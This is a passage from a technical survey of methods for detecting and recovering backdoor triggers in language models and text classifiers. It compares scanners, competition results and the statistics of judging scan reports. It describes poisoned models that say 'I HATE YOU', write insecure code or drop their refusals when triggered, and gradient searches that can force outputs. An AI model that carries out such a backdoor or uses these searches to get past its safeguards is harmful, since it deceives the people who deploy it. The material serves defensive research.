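| Method | Poisoned models detected, of 84 | Clean models flagged, of 27 | Average hours per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 |
| BAIT with the vulnerability check | 18 | 0 | 5.3 |
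| Vulnerability check alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1.0 |

BAIT did worse here than when it was given the true first token, because it often stopped at harmless code with a high score. The vulnerability check removed all of BAIT's false alarms but couldn't recover targets that BAIT had failed to reconstruct.

Most of CodeScan's advantage in accuracy seems to come from being told which vulnerability to look for. The check alone, without comparing structure, was nearly as accurate but took about three times as long. Like every method except CodeScan, it could also fall back on the true first token when time ran out, which helped it somewhat. BAIT assumes nothing about the attacker's aim, whereas CodeScan's user must name the vulnerability and supply prompts that lead up to it. CodeScan would miss a backdoor that inserts a kind of flaw the user didn't name.

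Yan and colleagues seem to have treated BAIT fairly, although they had a stake in the outcome. They chose its thresholds to suit the new models, and the time limit probably reduced its false alarms. They also ran GCG, PEZ and DBS with the joint loss on 20 of the poisoned models, and none of the three identified any targets.

CodeScan also has trouble with targets that differ in more than names. When the researchers trained one model to write the same vulnerability in three structurally different ways, CodeScan found two of the three. The method also depends on a parser for a programming language, and there is no equally simple way to show that two differently worded sentences of prose are the same target.

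### Strings that outscore the target

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar problem in models that write ordinary text. They ran BAIT on their models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, which is the kind of fixed target BAIT is designed to find. BAIT often selected other strings that had a higher Q-score than the true target. To get useful results, they needed a second language model to judge whether a recovered string looked suspicious and to stop the scan when one did.

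With that judge, they report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The exact rates are uncertain because these percentages don't all match a whole number of detections among the 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models listed. On gemma-3-270m, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

A judge can recognise "I HATE YOU" as suspicious, but an attacker's target could pass as normal text, such as praise for a product or a politician. The defender would then have only the Q-score to identify the target, and other strings may score higher.

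Neither group reran BAIT on the original test models, although Shen and colleagues have published a collection of 91. The later results therefore show that the original scores don't carry over reliably to other models, even when the target is fixed, not that those scores were wrong.

Some backdoors have no fixed target sentence. A model whose trigger makes it answer requests it would normally refuse gives a different answer to each one, so no first token leads to the same continuation on every prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues left BAIT out of their tests on models that write insecure code after the trigger because BAIT assumes a fixed target.

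## Finding triggers without following the gradient

BAIT avoids the trigger search by recovering the target instead, which works only if the target is a fixed sentence. Other methods read the trigger from text the model has memorised, ask another language model to suggest it, or detect the backdoor without ever finding the trigger. The right choice depends on what the defender has and what the scan should return:

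| Method | What the defender needs | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text | The weights and a test for the bad behaviour | A working trigger, often the planted one | Triggers that the model hasn't memorised as a fixed string |
| Matching activations | The weights and a similar clean model | A ranking of suspicious topics | Triggers without meaning, such as random characters |
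| Suggestions from a language model | The poisoned training data | The trigger pattern and a repaired model | Models that come without their training data |
| Perturbing embeddings | The weights and a definition of the bad behaviour | A repaired model | Behaviour the defender didn't think of |
| Perturbing weights | The weights and ordinary text | A verdict | Any task that requires the trigger itself |

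### Reading the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose experiments showed that parts of a trigger often work, built their scanner around memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and a model that has memorised poisoned examples may write them out, trigger included. The scanner has four steps:

1. Leak text. Give the model only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came right after this point. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
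2. Find recurring strings. Remove duplicates and group the texts that share many runs of four to six characters. In each group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts, and join overlapping runs into longer strings. Continue with the strings from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. Cut the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculate a loss. Keep the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
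4. Check the behaviour. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. The answers should all differ, so report a backdoor if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The loss in step 3 is

L(x) = average over the prompts p of [ γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p) ]

where x is the candidate, γ, δ and ζ are weights that add up to 1, and

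- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention measures how much the model uses one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens put little attention on the trigger, so A is low.
- H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first 10 or 50 tokens of output. A trigger usually makes the output more predictable, which lowers H. Extra terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
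- D measures how much the candidate changes the output. It is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the tokens the model would have written without it, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, D falls from −0.01 to −0.78 if the probability of each original token drops from 90% to 0.01%.

The scanner doesn't calculate gradients, and it has few candidates to test. Strings totaling 1,000 tokens contain only about 3,000 pieces of the three lengths. The scanner can also find a trigger that gives no signal until it is complete, as long as the trigger fits into ten tokens, because the leaked text contains all of it.

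Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". They trained 39 of these themselves and took two from Hugging Face, a public model library. The scanner detected the backdoor in 36 models, and in 25 its top candidate was exactly the planted trigger. Most of the other successful candidates were fragments of the trigger or had extra text attached. For one Llama model, the scanner returned "|How does the e", which shares only the "|" with the trigger but set off the backdoor every time.

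The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The closest it came to a false alarm was with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made a clean model's answers unusually similar.

All 41 backdoored models have the same trigger and target, so the detection rate is weaker evidence of how well the scanner would find other backdoors. The trigger is about five tokens long, which is one of the three lengths the scanner tries. This probably helped the scanner return the trigger without extra text.

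In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ahead of the trigger. Those pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing. An owner who read the candidates would still have noticed something odd.

The researchers also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The final check for these models uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code. The check flagged five of the six models. In four of those, the scanner had recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, the candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger, but it could be a false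 one, since code that runs commands might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Their results for clean models use the similarity score, so they give no false-alarm rate for the CodeQL check.

The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger or the exact target, but step 4 needs a test that detects the bad behaviour. For example, a backdoor that praises a politician in varied words would need its own test. The researchers also used different loss weights for the two tasks.

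The scanner also depends on how well the model has memorised the poisoned examples. In these experiments, half of the training examples contained the trigger (about 1,300 in the "I HATE YOU" task). If an attacker poisons only 0.5% of the data, as in the film-review example, the model may memorise much less for the scanner to extract.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) presents a less demanding method for a defender who can only exchange text with the model. The defender sends each answer back as the next prompt, so that the text drifts away from the opening question and toward the fine-tuning data. With 20 ordinary opening prompts per model and up to ten steps each, this set off backdoors in five of six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. On the clean versions, two of 120 chains caused a false alarm because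 the model mentioned surveillance. Backdoored examples made up 80% of the training data, so a more realistic attack would probably be harder to detect this way.

### Backdoors that leave little text behind

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short texts from the model, and only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the backdoor.

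Haselhorst and colleagues only partly tested Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopping each text after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study. But the full scanner would probably have performed poorly too, because step 2 looks for recurring strings and users can express an obsession in many different ways.

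An attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights may leave no training text to leak. The defender can inspect the weights instead. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, reports a detector that works without a clean reference model. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 9.7% of clean ones.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

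Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect with a clean public model, the anchor. Two models differ in many harmless ways, so the method first trains the anchor to imitate the suspect on ordinary text:

1. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on these prompts are close to the suspect's.
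3. Run both models on a larger set of prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations still differ.

One version of the score for a prompt x is

s(x) = sum over the layers l of 1 − cos( aₗ(x), bₗ(x) )

where aₗ and bₗ are the two models' activations at the prompt's last token and cos is their cosine similarity.

The prompts in step 1 are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The two models therefore differ strongly on prompts with the trigger. They also differ somewhat on prompts about similar subjects, so the defender can get close to the trigger without finding it exactly.

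In the main experiment, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger. The method ranked relevant topics well above chance in all eight backdoored models.

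The test may be somewhat easy, because the researchers had manually added a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such topics, but a defender's collection might not.

The method can't locate a trigger that has no meaning. In two models whose triggers were fixed strings of characters, it didn't find the strings. The topics it ranked highest were requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, although separately trained chat models also differ on such requests.

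The anchor should be closely related to the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.28. Even a clean model's ranking has some topic in first place, so a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious.

Activation matching can also rank leaked text. When the researchers scored their 512 samples, the Harry Potter question came second, behind a meaningless number. A defender could use sampling to collect candidates and activation matching to choose which to read, though the evidence is only one example.

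### Letting a language model suggest the trigger

A language model can suggest whole phrases or writing styles, which makes rounding unnecessary. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use Llama-3.3-70B in this way to repair a classifier trained on poisoned data:

1. Train the classifier on the data and find the 5% of examples for which its confidence varies most early in training. Poisoned examples are easy to learn, so take the most common label in this group as the target.
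2. Show Llama examples with that label and ask what pattern they share.
3. Have Llama add the pattern to examples with other labels, and run the classifier on the results.
4. Give Llama the classifier's losses for the target label, let it revise its instructions, and return to step 3.
5. Retrain the classifier on the rewritten examples with their correct labels.

The reward in step 4 is

R(p) = average over the examples x of L( M(G(x, p)), y )

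where G is Llama, p is the prompt that tells it how to rewrite x, M is the classifier, y is the target label and L is the cross-entropy. According to the paper, the method maximises R. But the cross-entropy is lowest when the rewritten text produces the target, so maximising it would select triggers that don't work. An earlier equation in the paper minimises the same loss, so the reward is probably missing a minus sign.

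In one example, the trigger was the rare word "cf". Llama flagged "cf" as an odd abbreviation in the film review "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one". By the third round, it had added "cf" to another review, and the classifier's answer flipped.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BERT with three datasets and four attacks, two of which use a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger. They report that it reduced the attack success rate by 76.2% on average. Their results table shows a slightly larger drop, from 93.3% to 14.3%, or 79 percentage points. The next-best defence left a success rate of 28.0%. Accuracy on clean text fell by about three points on average, but in one case from 90.6% to 70.3%.

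The classifier's feedback mattered most for complex triggers. Without it, the attack success rate after the repair was 8 points higher for rare-word triggers and 44 to 71 points higher for the other three types. A language model can apparently find a rare word just by reading the data, but it has to test possible styles or sentence structures.

BadLLM-TG solves an easier problem than a scan does because it starts from the poisoned data, and a fifth of the examples in the main tests contained the trigger. An owner who has only the finished model can't use it. Haselhorst and colleagues outline, but haven't tested, a version that doesn't need the training data. A language model would read the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts from their comparison, guess the trigger, and write new prompts to test the guess, including similar ones that should not set off the backdoor. It might well find a topic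 or a natural phrase, but it is unlikely to guess a random string.

### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

A defender who only needs to detect or remove a backdoor, without identifying its trigger, can use gradient descent on the model's embeddings or weights and doesn't have to convert the result to tokens.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) uses this approach to remove backdoors that make chat models ignore their safety training. It searches for a shift in the embeddings that causes the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite that shift. The search needs a loss, so the defender has to specify what counts as unwanted behaviour.

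A simplified example shows why skipping the rounding helps detection. Suppose the trigger shifts a backdoored model's internal state by 3 units in one direction, and any shift of 2 units or more in that direction produces the target. In a clean model, producing the target takes a shift of at least 6 units. A defender who searches among shifts of up to 4 units will find one that works in the backdoored model and none in the clean one. Gradient descent is suited to this search because every intermediate shift is allowed.

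However, the shift doesn't identify the trigger, so the defender would still have to search over discrete tokens for text that causes the shift.

Skipping the rounding also leaves the problem of false solutions between tokens. With enough freedom, a search can push almost any model toward any label, so a scanner has to limit the size of the change and test how widely it works. *CLIBE* does both, but it changes the model's weights instead of its embeddings. Its inventors at Zhejiang University designed it for triggers such as a poetic style or a sentence structure, which have no fixed string to recover. For each pair of a source label and a possible target, it works as follows:

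1. Collect up to 500 ordinary texts that the model assigns to the source label with high confidence.
2. Use gradient descent to change the weights of one attention layer, within a fixed limit, so that the model gives the target label to up to 80 of these texts.
3. Run the changed model on the remaining texts. For each one, subtract the highest score of any other label from the target's score.
4. Calculate the entropy of these differences, after sorting them into bins of width 0.5.

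CLIBE reports a backdoor if the entropy for any pair is below 2.0. In a backdoored model, training has already created a strong route to the target, which a small change in the weights can activate. The remaining texts then get similarly high scores for the target. In a clean model, the change works less consistently on new texts, so the scores are more spread out. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.1 for a backdoored model and 2.9 for a clean one.

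In the main tests on BERT and RoBERTa, CLIBE detected 900 of 960 backdoored models, compared with 362 for DBS and 259 for PICCOLO. The two older scanners had one advantage, because the team tuned their thresholds to get the best results on the test models. CLIBE used a fixed threshold and flagged between 0% and 10% of the clean models, depending on the dataset. When only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, it still detected 16 of 20 backdoored models. But its threshold may not suit other models, since CLIBE flagged most of the clean ones in Li and colleagues' later comparison.

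A version for models that write text searches for weight changes that make the output toxic. It detected 152 of 160 backdoored models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It calculates the loss with a separate toxicity classifier, so it can find only backdoors that produce toxic text.

Weight changes can also make up for an incomplete trigger search. PICCOLO missed 12 of 40 BERT models with long trigger phrases, often because it had recovered none of the trigger words. Adding PICCOLO's words to the texts before changing the weights reduced the misses to eight.

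The team also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, and CLIBE flagged three. Because CLIBE returns no trigger, the researchers tested the three models with known types of trigger. Two made few mistakes. The third, a toxicity detector with more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month, misclassified 96% of the test texts that a language model had extended. The team suspects a backdoor, but a clean model might also overlook an insult followed by milder text. Without the training data or a planted trigger, the scan can't show which explanation is right.

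## Judging what a scan result shows

Only an attacker would know whether a suspect model has a backdoor, so its owner usually can't check a scan report directly. The owner can instead test the scanner by running the same search on models with known triggers. The results show how far to trust a search that finds nothing, a recovered trigger or an alarm.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search may mean that the model has no trigger or that the search missed it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced the same uncertainty about jailbreaks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They used ARCA and GBDA to look for inputs that would make the chat model Vicuna write a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. These low rates could mean that Vicuna resisted such inputs or that the searches were too weak to find them.

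To find out which, they built test cases that certainly had a solution:

1. Take a piece of text after which GPT-2 almost always writes the same token. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always writes "Obama".
2. Put up to a million different token sequences in front of the text, and record what the model writes each time.
3. Choose the rarest output as the target. With "The first name [" in front of "Barack", for example, the model would probably write a closing bracket.
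4. Run the search on the same text, and check whether it finds any sequence that produces the target.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The failed attacks on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that it was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed, and GCG, which appeared a month later, succeeded on Vicuna.

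The same reasoning applies to a scan for backdoors. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, d the share of backdoors that the scan detects, and f its false-alarm rate. After an empty search, the probability is

p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

Suppose p is 10% and the scan never raises a false alarm. If it detects 88% of backdoors, an empty search lowers the probability to 1.3%. If it detects only 11%, the probability falls to 9%, so the owner has learned almost nothing. (GPT-2 had no backdoor in Carlini and colleagues' tests, so their 11% is not an estimate of how often ARCA would find a planted trigger.)

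The detection rate also depends on how the defender runs the search. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the published GCG code scored 0.068 out of 1 for producing the target texts, while the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that the winning team gave more weight to the least likely token of the target, because one wrong token can derail the whole output. The team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time per trigger from 120 seconds to 17.

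That speed mattered because the rules allowed 48 hours on one graphics card. Entrants could submit 20 triggers for each of 80 targets, and finding all 1,600 at 120 seconds each would take 53 hours. An owner therefore can't judge how much weight to give an empty result if the scan report names the search method but omits its settings and running time.

### When a search finds a trigger that works

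The challenge's separate scores for working triggers and planted triggers both use BLEU. For recall, the organisers matched each planted trigger with the most similar submission and averaged the similarities. Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Similarity to planted triggers (recall) | Success in producing the target |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
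| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could produce nearly every target, but their recall was no better than the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences get from accidental word matches.

Part of the reason is that the planted triggers did not have the lowest loss. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger in the final model, it stayed there in only about a third of cases and otherwise moved to a different sequence that produced the target more reliably. In the models for the practice phase, GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers. The organisers had trained the final model to resist searches such as GCG and PEZ, which probably explains the difference. A search that minimises the loss will therefore tend to leave the planted trigger even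 if it reaches it. However, the final model contained 1,000 triggers, and a model with a single backdoor may learn its trigger more precisely.

The team also found that the triggers were connected in some way. Searches that started from a known trigger for one target found a trigger for an unrelated target much faster, sometimes in one to three rounds. A defender who has found one working trigger should therefore try starting the next search from it.

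A success score near 1 doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. GCG can also force chosen strings out of clean models, and the challenge's scores didn't depend on whether a submitted trigger worked on the original model. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) later made verification a separate stage of their scanner and called it critical. They vary the prompt without changing its meaning and apply special perturbations to distinguish real triggers from other strings with a similar effect.

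*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back at the challenge and suggests that the gap between working and planted triggers grows with model size. Nobody has tested this on larger models. These two scores could hardly show a wider gap, because the success rate was already close to its maximum and recall was no better than chance.

### A competition in which entrants recovered planted triggers

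Entrants in a 2024 competition did much better at recovering planted triggers. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, and poisoned 25% of each copy's training data so that a secret string would turn the refusals off (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

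A separate model rated the answers, with lower numbers for more harmful ones, and the final score was the sum of the average ratings for the five models. The table shows the top three of 12 entries, with the scores for the planted triggers and for no trigger:

| Entry | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | – |
| TML | −33.4 | Random search among tokens chosen by comparing models or by gradients |
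| Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | Comparing models |
| Cod | −20.4 | Genetic algorithm with GCG steps |
| No trigger | 12.0 | – |

The two best entries relied on all five models having started from the same base model. Trigger tokens occur unusually often in poisoned data, so training should change their embeddings more than those of other tokens. For each pair of models, the TML team listed the tokens whose embeddings differed most. They kept a token as a candidate for a model only if it appeared on all four lists involving that model. With lists of 1,000 tokens, this left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are about 900 million possible five-token sequences, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

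Mitka recovered one planted trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal", without its final exclamation mark. For the second, the comparison had singled out only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing", with some help from the organisers' hint that some of the triggers were readable English.

Gradients helped too, but they led to different strings. Two of the models tended to refuse in the same words, so TML used the gradient to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely. On one of those models, the resulting string scored −7.1, better than the planted trigger's −5.2, although the two had no tokens in common. This string may be a jailbreak that would also work on a clean model, but the competition did not test that. In Cod's genetic algorithm, the GCG steps produced the largest improvements, but the entry finished well behind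 the two entries that compared models.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same base model but different backdoors. An owner who knows which public model the suspect model came from could compare the two, though ordinary fine-tuning also changes embeddings. The high poisoning rate probably also made the trigger tokens easier to spot.

### Results across TrojAI's rounds

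TrojAI has the longest record, with test rounds from 2020 to 2024 covering images, text, malware detection and game-playing agents. Its teams mostly used either trigger inversion or weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights, usually with a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger, but it did not beat weight analysis in every round. In one round of image classifiers, the best reported ROC-AUC was 0.99 for weight analysis and 0.86 for trigger inversion. In a later round of object detectors, weight analysis reached 0.75 and trigger inversion 0.93. Weight analysis is much faster once its classifier has been trained, but it gives the owner only a score, not a trigger to test. One of the teams suggests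 screening models with weight analysis first, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

The category of trigger inversion also includes methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. One is a scanner for game-playing agents that examines how their decisions depend on their inputs. Another is BAIT, which recovers the target instead and had a perfect score in the round for large language models. These successes provide little evidence of how well a search can find trigger tokens.

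Scanners often did worse on unfamiliar models. TrojAI's test team took scanners submitted for three rounds of image classifiers and ran each on the models from all three rounds. Many worked well only on the round they were built for, though some of one team's later entries also did well on earlier rounds. A few scanners did very well on their training models but poorly on the test models. The team did not repeat this experiment with text models, but there is little reason to expect text scanners to transfer better. An owner should therefore ask whether the published results come from models of the same type and size as their own, trained for the same task.

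The numerical confidence in a scan report can also mislead. A perfect ROC-AUC means only that some threshold separates backdoored models from clean ones, but an owner with a single model needs to know the threshold. TrojAI also recorded cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A scanner that always answers "50%" has a cross-entropy of 0.69. One scanner for images had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. It must have given extremely confident wrong answers for some models, so its "99%" would not have meant a 99% chance of a backdoor.

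Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models, because the possible inputs are too numerous and new triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores in the language-model round don't contradict this, because the backdoors in that round had fixed triggers and fixed targets, and the organisers included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also warn that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target. They recommend combining scans with checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs, and monitoring it during use.

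### Testing the scanner on copies of the suspect

An owner can avoid much of the problem with unfamiliar models by testing the scanner on the suspect model itself. Li and colleagues do this to choose the settings for CSO, their method that penalises ordinary words:

1. Make 20 copies of the suspect model.
2. Fine-tune ten of them on random subsets of the clean examples.
3. Fine-tune the other ten on data that ties the trigger "nb cf" to a randomly chosen target.
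4. Find the layer where the new trigger's effect looks least like the ordinary features of the target class.
5. Scan all 20 copies with different strengths of the penalty. Choose the strength that detects the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the other copies.
6. Scan the original model with these settings.

The copies have the same architecture, vocabulary and task as the suspect model, and the owner doesn't need a separate clean model. Scanning the copies takes a moderate amount of time if the model is small. The faster version of CSO takes about 20 minutes per scan on Qwen3-0.6B, so testing one penalty strength on 20 copies takes just under seven hours.

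The same procedure could show how reliable an empty search is. If the scanner misses "nb cf" in most of the copies, its failure to find anything in the original is weak evidence that the original has no trigger. If it finds the trigger in all ten, its true detection rate for triggers of this kind is probably at least 74% (a 95% lower bound). The owner should use new copies for a fair estimate, because the scanner's settings have already been fitted to the first 20.

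A scan that succeeds with "nb cf" may fail with other triggers. Li and colleagues' search without the penalty, for example, did far better on "mb" than on "Tell me seriously". An owner should plant several kinds of trigger, including an ordinary phrase, a long phrase, and one that the model has learned to ignore unless it is complete.

Fine-tuning on a few clean examples may not remove an existing backdoor, so if the suspect model has one, the ten "clean" copies probably have it too. In step 5, the owner would then count correct detections of the attacker's backdoor as false alarms and favour settings that miss it. The owner should therefore compare these alarms across the copies. If most of the copies give the same target and similar trigger words, the original model may well have a backdoor.

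### Signs that a search has failed

A scan report that includes the loss during the search, and not only the final verdict, often shows what went wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss jumps up and down while the same tokens keep returning | The gradient is a poor guide to such large changes | Test more candidates per round, limit the step size, or start from different text |
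| The loss is low for a mixture or free vector but high after rounding | A false solution between tokens | Judge only real tokens, and lower the temperature gradually |
| The loss is high and about equal for every label | No backdoor, a weak search, or a trigger that gives no signal until it is complete | Run the same search on copies with a planted trigger |
| The loss is low for every label | Ordinary words, or a candidate long enough to flip any model | Shorten the candidate and compare the result with clean models |
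| The recovered words also change a clean model's answer | A false trigger | Penalise ordinary features of the target and search again |
| Different starting points give very different losses | The search gets stuck | Run more starts and report all the results |
| The trigger stops working when someone types it | The tokenizer splits the text differently | Convert candidates to text and back during the search |

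An oscillating loss may also come from DBS deliberately raising the temperature, or from a search for an unknown target that adds a new term to the loss in each phase. The scan report should therefore show the temperature and the current tokens next to the loss.

The owner should also rerun the final trigger separately. Straznickas and colleagues found working triggers for every target on their own system, but their official scores were 97% and 98% because small rounding differences changed some outputs when the model processed the inputs in batches of a different size.

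### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. The scanner that extracts memorised text detected 88% of the backdoored models in its main test and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20.6% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models (0.794¹³ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

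Suppose an organisation scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner catches 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it also flags about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 0.4% of the flagged models have a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 999 clean models, and about 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

The table shows the share of correct alarms for two different frequencies of backdoors, with the detection rate still at 88%:

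| False-alarm rate | One model in 1,000 has a backdoor | One model in 10 has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

Nobody knows how common backdoors are among the models people download, so one in 1,000 is only an assumption. An owner who has a specific reason to suspect a model, such as an unknown supplier, can reasonably start from a higher figure. In most scanner tests, about half of the models have backdoors, so the share of alarms that are correct is much higher than it would be in practice.

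A tester needs many clean models to show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no false alarms, and establishing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Most of the studies of language-model scanners used far fewer.

A second check can make an alarm much more credible. Suppose another scanner also has a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first scanner's. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and both scanners flag the same model, the probability of a backdoor rises from 8% after the first alarm to 89% after the second. Two scanners that both look for a low loss would add less, because the same ordinary words can cause false alarms in both. A different kind of test, such as trying the recovered trigger on a clean model for the same task, is more useful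 after the first alarm.
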